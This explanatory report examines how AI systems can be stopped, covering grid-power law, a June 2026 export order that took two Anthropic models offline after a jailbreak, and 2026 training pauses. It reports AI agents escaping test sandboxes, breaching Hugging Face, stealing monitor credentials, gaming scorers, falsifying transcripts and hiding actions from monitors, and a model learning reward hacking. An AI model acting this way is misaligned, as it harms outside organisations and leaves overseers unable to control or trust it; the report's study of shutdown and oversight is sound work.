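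The federal government's closest power is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, explains that it authorises the Energy Department to order the "temporary" connection of power plants or transmission lines during a war or an emergency. Ari Peskoe of Harvard told Spotlight PA (2026) that the department has generally used these orders to let generators run as much as possible in heat waves and cold snaps, without the usual pollution limits.

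In 2026 the department began applying section 202(c) to data centres. Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* describes an order of 18 May that lets PJM, which operates the grid across parts of 13 states, direct data centres to use their backup generators. PJM may do this only as a last resort, when rolling blackouts are close or have begun. The order relieves the grid while keeping the computers running, so it would not stop a training run.

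A contract can give a utility authority that the statute does not. OpenAI plans a campus in Effingham County, Georgia, that would need about 3,200 megawatts. NetNewsLedger's *OpenAI offers to reduce data-centre demand when power grids are strained* (2026) reports that Georgia Power could cut the campus's supply by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand is high. The agreement is about strain on the grid, and even if the utility could use it for safety, it would be a poor shutoff because the campus would keep about 2,200 megawatts. That could run roughly three million H100-equivalents at the average efficiency of the world's AI chips, not counting power for cooling. A training run using all of them would reach 10^26 operations in about a day.

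Still, the Georgia contract shows that a data centre operator will accept outside control over its power in return for something it wants. OpenAI says it will seek agreements for other American campuses that specify how much each can reduce its demand, how quickly and for how long. A regulator could add a safety clause to such an agreement, with a separate trigger and a requirement to disconnect all power, including the backup generators.

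Without such a clause, Colgan and colleagues expect officials to go to court if the companies will not act. Heatmap News warns that an AI agent might copy itself elsewhere before a judge decided. Copying a trillion weights would take 27 minutes, so the agent could finish even if the judge ruled fairly quickly. Colgan and colleagues concede that a power cut is unlikely to work against any system that moves faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

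They also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. California's plan, published three weeks later, partly addresses this criticism by calling for regular tests of shutdown protocols. Bills in Congress would create new federal powers.

### What changes at a training site

The legal finding applies equally to training sites because Section 202(c) concerns the supply of electricity and does not distinguish between training a model and serving one. A governor or an energy secretary who wanted to cut power to a training cluster would face the same obstacles.

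The hardware for a training run is much easier to find than the few dozen chips that run a finished model, which could be in any of thousands of buildings. Relatively few companies run a cluster of 100,000 chips. The exception is a training run spread over many small sites.

A training run is also harder to move than a finished model. To continue it elsewhere, the developer needs another large cluster with free capacity, and those are scarce, so shutting down the site can delay the project by weeks or months. This makes a shutdown a good way to prevent a more capable model from being built. It does much less to prevent use of the half-trained model, since somebody may be able to run the last saved checkpoint on far less hardware.

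A slow court may still be fast enough in some cases. If a run takes 29 days, as in the earlier example of 100,000 H100s, three quarters of the work is still undone when an order arrives after a week. But a cluster the size of Prometheus would have finished the same run about three days before the order arrived.

Backup power is harder to judge. A cloud company that serves hospitals and banks cannot accept a blackout, but a training run loses little because it can resume afterward. An operator might therefore buy only enough generators for storage and cooling, leaving most of the AI chips without backup. Cutting grid power would then stop the run within minutes. It is unclear how many frontier sites are built this way, and a regulator would have to inspect each one to find out.

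Training is harder to stop, for two reasons. At sites that Google and Meta run for themselves, the third and fourth steps merge into one, because a company that refuses to stop its model will also refuse to switch off its machines. The fifth step does not help much either, because a training run continues without an internet connection. That leaves a court order against the company and, as a weak last resort, cutting grid power.

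The risk that the system itself will resist shutdown depends on the kind of training. A model that is only learning to predict text has no tools for hiding anything or opening accounts. Later training often lets a model run programs and take actions, and the white paper's warnings about false logs and unknown credentials then apply to training too.

### What a stop costs other people

Cancelling a job affects one developer. Closing a cloud account can also interrupt services the developer's customers depend on, and powering down a building stops every tenant. In the colocation example, a hospital that keeps its patient records two rows away from the dangerous system would lose access to them, and the people who ordered the shutdown might not know the hospital was there. An operator with good customer records could warn the hospital first, or switch off only the racks running the dangerous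 system.

A sudden shutdown can also disrupt the grid. Power plants must match demand closely, and too much supply can make them fail just as too little can. The two Virginia incidents each removed less than 2,000 megawatts of demand. Mike Bryson, a senior vice president at PJM, said that this "didn't cause an emergency" but that he worried about losing 3,000 or 5,000 at once. Suddenly disconnecting OpenAI's planned Georgia campus at full load would remove more than 3,000 megawatts. Georgia is outside PJM's area and its grid may respond differently, but any grid operator would want warning and would probably prefer to reduce the load in stages, which takes longer.

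Damage to the site's own equipment is a smaller concern for a single stop. Malik reports in *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids* that hundreds of thousands of chips can start and stop work together within milliseconds during training. Half the demand of a gigawatt site can disappear and return every few seconds, though the load may look steady from hour to hour. These swings have cracked turbines and worn out batteries. One more swing adds little damage, and the operator can reduce the strain by switching machines off in groups.

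A false alarm usually does less harm when it stops a training run than when it cuts off a model people depend on. Suppose an automatic monitor wrongly stops a run on 100,000 H100s once a month, and staff need four hours each time to check and restart it. That is 48 hours a year, or about 0.5% of the cluster's time, worth roughly $7 million of a $1.3 billion yearly rent. A developer could afford that for a useful safeguard. If the same monitor cut off a model that a power company or an ambulance service relied on, people could die during a four-hour outage.

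This difference is a good reason to set the triggers separately. A suspicious reading from a monitor could be enough to pause a training job and cut its outside links, while shutting down a shared building should require a named person with evidence. According to Axios, OpenAI is working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic stop is fast enough to catch a system that copies itself within half an hour, but it also acts on a faulty reading before anyone can object.

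Opponents of a mandatory kill switch fear that the switch itself could be dangerous, as the Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues. The fear is reasonable if a law creates a new remote channel through which an official, or someone who has stolen the official's password, could shut down any data centre in the country. It is less reasonable if the law requires operators to keep and test controls they already have, because an intruder with an administrator's credentials can already cancel jobs.

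### Planning before an emergency

RAND, an American research organisation, has done much of the work on emergency planning. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines a loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. Colgan and colleagues adopt this definition because it leaves out misuse and ordinary breakdowns, where an official can find an owner and give an order.

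Somani and colleagues want governments to help protect model weights and algorithms from theft, and want developers to build security into their systems from the start. These precautions determine whether a shutdown can contain the model, because stopping the cluster is enough only if every copy of the weights is on disks the operator controls. If someone has already taken a copy, they can still use the model elsewhere.

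RAND has also rehearsed the decisions in exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that participants without clear triggers for a national crisis debated what they faced when they should have been responding, and that they asked for escalation thresholds agreed in advance. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a US exercise in which participants acted as the National Security Council's top committee during a robot insurgency. Exercises like these can show who hesitates and why, but they don't test whether an operator can power down 100,000 chips.

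The exercises also suggest that a shutdown duty should not just say "promptly" but specify which readings justify which kind of stop, who may order it outside working hours, and who takes over if that person does not answer. The Future Society, a policy organisation, notes that California, New York and the European Union now require companies to report AI incidents, but that no federal plan says what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Even a report made within 24 hours comes too late to help contain the incident it describes, though it can help with later ones.

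If a shutdown fails, the alternatives are much worse. A RAND paper by Vermeer explores three ways to fight a rogue AI that has spread around the world: a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to disable electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools built to hunt it. The first two would do enormous damage to everyone else. By comparison, an hour-long shutdown drill on a cluster of 100,000 H100s would cost about $144,000 in chip time, and the operator could hold it during planned maintenance.

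## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within five hours Anthropic had blocked all customers, including Americans, from both models. The department used export law and Anthropic complied, so nobody had to cut power to a data centre or cancel a training run. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

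### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

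Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got Fable 5 past some of its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary. Amazon did this even though it supplies computing capacity to Anthropic and has invested at least $13 billion in it, so a provider will sometimes report a customer against its own financial interest. But Amazon learned of the problem by testing the model, which operators don't do as part of renting out machines.

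Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next day:

| 12 June, Eastern Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Morning | Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, according to the administration |
| 1 pm | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 pm | A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived |
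| About 10 pm | Users lost access |

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the government had never previously indicated that it considered Fable 5 a security threat.

### What the letter prohibited

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China.

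This letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The letter covered foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving someone controlled technology as exporting it to their home country. Anthropic's own foreign employees also lost access. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

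Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order's two legal grounds. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites an expert who believed Commerce had never used this power before. The second is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will obtain an item. Lutnick cited that risk but did not explain what had raised it, so Anthropic had to infer from conversations that the cause was the jailbreak.

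### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic says that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". According to Axios, it was already keeping out foreign adversaries, presumably by checking where users were. But location doesn't reveal nationality:

| User | Did the order bar access? | Where the user appears to be |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Ohio | No | United States |
| Permanent resident in Texas | No | United States |
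| French student in Boston | Yes | United States |
| US citizen in London | Yes, as an export to Britain | Britain |
| British citizen in London | Yes | Britain |

Lutnick's order also covered foreigners inside the United States, such as a French student. If it had barred only use from abroad, Anthropic could have blocked foreign internet addresses and kept serving most customers at home. To find foreign users within the country, Anthropic would have had to ask everyone there for proof of citizenship or residence, and each mistake risked a penalty. Many people also use the models through other companies' software. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a business with Fable 5 built into its systems might have to keep it from its own foreign employees and contractors.

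Anthropic is the main source for what it could check. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose by putting more pressure on the government. Still, the technical explanation is believable, because few online services know their users' citizenship.

The order barred only foreigners, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably tell which customers were foreign. Ordinary screening would not have prevented this. The 2024 draft rule for cloud providers counted anyone located in the United States as a U.S. person, so a provider that followed it perfectly would still have treated a French student in the United States as an American. To apply an order to only some customers, a company must already have collected the information the order depends on, in this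 case nationality. Requiring a passport from every chatbot user in case such an order came would greatly reduce their privacy.

Exceptions were much easier to make for Mythos 5, because Anthropic knew which organisations used it. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and all their foreign employees. Anthropic then had to check only whether a customer was on the list.

### What kept running

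Anthropic withdrew two models and kept its others available, including Claude Opus 4.8. A cloud provider acting alone would have found it much harder to withdraw only those two. Amazon's cloud business cut off both models in every region at Anthropic's request, according to a Reuters report cited in The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*. The episode is therefore not evidence that a government can get a cloud provider to act against a customer.

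The order also provides no evidence about halting training. Anthropic kept the weights of both models, and the order did not prevent it from training new ones, although its foreign staff could not use these two to help. Rozenshtein (2026) warns in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that controls on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government.

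The government showed that it could use an existing law to get a deployed model withdrawn within hours, provided the company complied. Anthropic had refused the informal request but obeyed the letter the same evening. It was preparing to go public, so it had strong reasons to avoid prosecution. If it had kept the models online, officials would have had to go to court or find someone else to disconnect them.

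The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment that officials can trace by serial number. This is a good objection for open-weight models, which their developers cannot recall, but it is too strong for Fable 5, because the developer controlled access to the model and could shut it off in an evening.

### How access returned

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by 16 June, according to Herrera and Nolan. The letter of 26 June partly resolved the deadlock. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

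By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, among other terms. Anthropic lists four commitments of its own:

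- give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release
- notify officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- provide staff and computing capacity for joint research
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

None of the four deals with customer identification. If Commerce sent another letter with the same wording, Anthropic would probably have to cut off everyone's access again.

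### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, defended the order by saying the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. According to Tom's Hardware, he said the government had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to a Politico report quoted in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

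Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, however, found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the exploit, even its own small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

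These results show that what Amazon obtained was not dangerous in itself, but not how much someone could obtain with the same technique. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi proposes a better test, which is to take unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models cannot, and see whether someone using the jailbreak on Fable 5 can exploit it without knowing where to look. It is unclear whether anyone has run this test.

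The jailbreak also does not explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards to bypass. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that the White House feared Chinese access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, add that Anthropic had expanded a government-approved list of 111 organisations by about 50, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. News accounts identified the company as SK Telecom, which denied any such links. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Screening partner organisations may therefore have mattered as much to the decision as the jailbreak did.

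### Users abroad

Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, said that British researchers, companies and hospitals had been using or testing the model when a foreign government switched it off. The order also shut out the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a nation can be "unplugged overnight" if it depends on others for technology.

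The order gave the existing demand for independence from American suppliers a concrete example. The European Commission had already proposed measures to strengthen European chips, cloud services and AI earlier that month. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer quoted by Bracy, advised companies to plan for AI models becoming unavailable, as they would for other interruptions to their business.

The order took a tool for finding flaws in their software away from foreign defenders and, for two weeks or more, from American ones too. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, so the order hurt defenders more than attackers. That argument depends on Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak added little. If Fable 5 could have given attackers much more than other models did,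 a two-week pause would have been easier to justify.

### Whether access to a model is an export

Users sent questions to Fable 5 and received answers, while the model's weights stayed on servers. Under Commerce's long-standing advice on cloud computing, this kind of remote use was generally not an export, which is why the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

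A deemed export requires a "release" of technology to a foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that, according to Commerce's 2016 explanation, merely potential access to technology is not a release. Commerce might reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, by asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the regulations expressly exclude compiled code from deemed exports, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from it. The comparison is persuasive. If it is right, Commerce had no authority to restrict access by foreigners inside the United States, and that part of the order was what made Anthropic shut out Americans as well.

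Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein found its legal basis "facially plausible". The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, not particular answers. The military-intelligence rule is also a poor fit because it covers a short list of countries, while the letter applied to every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but calls the letter's worldwide reach "without precedent".

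Four members of the House, two from each party, questioned the procedure in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process in the 2018 act, what evidence it had, and who would decide when to restore access. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for a judge to block. Commerce's November rule on rented chips regulates the hardware instead, so it avoids much of the question.

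Just Security partly defends Commerce on the grounds that, without broader safety rules, the department may have had no tool except private letters to single companies. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but calls for a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Lutnick's letter set no standard that other developers could check their models against.

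Other developers also had to respond to the order. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, and another person called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. Rozenshtein wants Congress to replace such arrangements with a defined process. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill now before Congress, cites the June order.

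## The training pauses of 2026 at OpenAI and Anthropic

The June order left Anthropic free to keep training. Later that summer, Anthropic and OpenAI each halted parts of their training, without a government order, after their models broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI paused again in September. Most of the evidence about these pauses comes from the two companies.

### The attack on Hugging Face

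In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the models as agents, programs that take many actions on their own, in environments it had tried to cut off from the internet. The agents got out through an internal software service and broke into Hugging Face, as OpenAI describes in its August 2026 technical report.

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents that communicated on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were trying to learn how to fool the automated scorer.

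The main events, with times in UTC, were these:

| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Investigated an alert about ExploitGym agents and let the run continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI's responders | Found that agents had taken over the internal service, and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI | Resumed cyber evaluations |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents | Reached the internet |
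| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents | Got into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face | Cut off the attackers' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Raised an alert about activity inside OpenAI's own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
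| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Found evidence that they were investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Told the public |

The date Hugging Face cut off access comes from Dubach's summary of the company's timeline. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

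### Eight days to notice, five and a half hours to act

OpenAI's tool raised the alert 8 days and 7 hours after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert, so detection took about 36 times as long as the initial response.

Even this comparison makes OpenAI's monitoring look better than it was. The alert of 19 July concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. OpenAI linked the agents to that attack because its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had itself shut the agents out about two days after they got in.

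OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, saw that the agents were using the internal service as a message board, and decided that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service, but incident response leaders still did not understand the significance of the message board. OpenAI began the July shutdown 22 days after the June alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. Better sensors would not have been enough without a rule for which alerts required a stop, similar to the escalation thresholds that participants in RAND's exercises asked for.

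The repair in early July also shows that a pause achieves little if the fix is incomplete. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the known weaknesses and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents had internet access again within about a day.

The five and a half hours after the alert also mattered, because every intrusion on 19 July for which OpenAI's report gives a time came after the alert. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

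Stopping every copy of the model took much longer than stopping the test. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 25 July the company halted all training and inference for the research model mainly responsible and for models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down a little-used copy from the same family that it had missed. About ten days passed between the first stop and the last known one, longer than OpenAI took to notice the attack, though it spent part of that time deciding how much to stop. The missed copy is a warning for anyone drafting a duty like SB 1047's "full shutdown", which covers every copy under the developer's control, because OpenAI overlooked it for six days while searching its own machines with every reason to succeed.

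Other incidents came to light even more slowly. CNews' *Создан «стоп-кран» для ChatGPT на случай его выхода из-под контроля* (2026) reports that the public learned only in September that OpenAI agents had taken over a German programmers' website in the spring. OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to investigate, and nine days later Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

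### What each company stopped

| | OpenAI, summer | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release; the start of its largest planned run | Reinforcement learning and internal inference for frontier models | Cyber evaluations; higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models |
| Continued | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research, product work | Security tests by teams of AI agents | Training that Anthropic considered lower-risk |
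| Length | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | 11 days, to 1 October | "Several weeks" for training |
| First public notice | 18 August | 25 September | 31 August |
| Ended? | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though some training environments were still paused on 31 August |

Each company decided for itself to pause and to resume training. All of these pauses were at the developer's level, where a company cancels or postpones its own training jobs.

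OpenAI took its first measures in July, when it paused inference in its research clusters for frontier-model runs that could execute code, according to its post of 18 August. The two-week halt applied only to reinforcement learning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* says that OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and test them against attacks. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, its next model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

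The hold on the largest run is limited evidence about shutdowns, because the run had not begun. Postponing a start is easier than interrupting a run that already occupies a cluster. OpenAI says it restarted work on the run on 28 August. Fortune (2026) reports that much other work continued throughout, and none of the accounts mentions a halt to pre-training, the earlier and usually larger stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data.

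This also makes the cost hard to estimate. Two idle weeks on 100,000 H100s would cost about $48 million at $1.44 per chip-hour, but OpenAI may have used the chips for other research or to serve customers. The company says that meeting its new security standards caused great cost and delay to frontier research, but gives no figure.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework when it announced the August pause.

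### The September pause and its end

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September. The model used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot.

This time detection apparently worked and the shutdown failed, the reverse of July. OpenAI says that a monitor, a second model watching the one in training, caught the incident, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. But TechSpot reports that the company's kill switch failed. If both accounts are right, quick detection is not enough either, and developers have to test the kill switch as carefully as the monitor.

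News reports differ on what prompted OpenAI's pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI decided to pause a few hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. The escape on 20 September is the better explanation, because the pause appears to have started that day. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

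OpenAI had promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up, which the company says it then fixed. Finding real flaws is better evidence of a serious test than finding none, but OpenAI alone decided when it had fixed enough.

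The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the public learned on 23 October that the pause had ended, 22 days after training restarted. In that time, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete three quarters of a 10^26 FLOP run. OpenAI had been similarly slow to disclose an earlier pause, when it withdrew a persistent research model from internal use. OpenAI had resumed limited use of the model several weeks before it described the episode, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

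Since October, OpenAI has trained its new models without live internet access. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l’AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti* describes an offline imitation of the web with copied pages and its own search index, and reports that Anthropic has taken the same step. This should help more than another round of repairs, because an agent that misuses a website in the imitation harms nobody outside it. Agents could still escape, since OpenAI's test agents also broke out of the virtual machines that separate them from the underlying computers.

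### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic paused outside organisations' cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own, but both have resumed. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check before each evaluation that the test environment cannot reach the internet, to tell the model explicitly what it may not touch, and to end any run that goes beyond those limits.

Anthropic paused training in its higher-risk environments (the sets of tasks and tools on which a model practises). During the pause, it built a classifier to look for escape attempts. Anthropic says that "the majority" of reinforcement learning has resumed, which suggests that the pause affected a good deal of it. It gives no percentage or dates, so outsiders cannot work out how much computing it gave up.

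Anthropic had also intervened in training before the summer. In February, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, staff saw signs that the model was learning to win rewards without doing its tasks properly. They went back to a saved copy from three days earlier, changed the environments and continued training. On a cluster of 100,000 H100s, three lost days would cost about $10 million. Besides limiting the cost of a stop, saved copies can thus let a developer undo harmful learning without discarding the whole model. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, which does not stop training, and found problems in more than 10% of them.

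By late November, neither company had announced a general halt. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), citing Axios, reports that Anthropic had delayed a stage of pre-training to strengthen security, and that staff at both companies were debating whether to stop training more advanced models.

### A faster switch

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs. Each job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before the model can produce anything. If someone has stopped the job, Control Room denies permission. For frontier research, requests are also denied if Control Room itself breaks down. Petrie's chip licences also stop work by default, but with Control Room, OpenAI itself issues the permissions and could change the software.

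A stop takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. The Register, a technology news site, asked how much damage a rogue agent could do in 35 seconds. CNews relayed this and raised the better question of how quickly the monitors would notice a problem. OpenAI's August report set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a concern. If staff cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. On that timetable, the 35 seconds are about 1% of the total. A monitor can also trigger a stop directly, which would avoid the wait for staff but not the time needed to recognise the problem.

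OpenAI claims that its newer monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and improving its ability to find that kind of behaviour, and the next incident may involve different behaviour.

The records that monitors read may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Both claims can be true only if the monitors use a different record from those transcripts. In October, METR and Redwood reported another weakness, which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards,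 but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

### Who could check, and what the cloud providers did

The METR and Redwood investigation is the main independent evidence about July, but its scope was narrow. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact private information from their report. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They did not examine how OpenAI responded or what it repaired. Their work therefore supports the account of the attack up to 13 July, but the timings of the shutdown from 19 July onwards come only from OpenAI. Anthropic planned an independent review by METR, but published its own account first.

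According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough inquiry would need the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. An investigator with that access could explain why agents misbehaved, but would still need usage records to confirm that a training run had stopped.

Cloud providers hold such records, but there is no documented case of a provider detecting these incidents or ordering, carrying out or confirming a pause. This is striking because OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their compute from outside providers, and the agents took over part of OpenAI's own cloud environment on 19 July. A tool that OpenAI used raised the alert, and OpenAI's staff stopped the runs. A provider may have helped without anyone saying so.

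Modal, a company that rents out computing environments, came closest to playing a provider's role. One of its customers had left a service open to anyone on the internet, and the agents used it to run code during the attack. Modal's technology chief, quoted by Willison (2026), says its own platform was not compromised. Ordinary customer screening would not have helped, because the account belonged to a real customer and the agents never had to open one.

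A provider could roughly check a future pause by reporting whether a developer's machines still seem to be training. But both OpenAI pauses mainly concerned reinforcement learning, the kind of training that is hardest to distinguish from inference. If OpenAI had switched the same chips to serving customers, the provider might have seen little change.

### From voluntary pauses to compelled ones

The pauses, one of which lasted 11 days despite competition, weaken any claim that a frontier developer cannot practically stop training. OpenAI stopped within days of deciding to, or sooner, and resumed without losing its models. It released new versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, less than seven weeks after the September pause ended.

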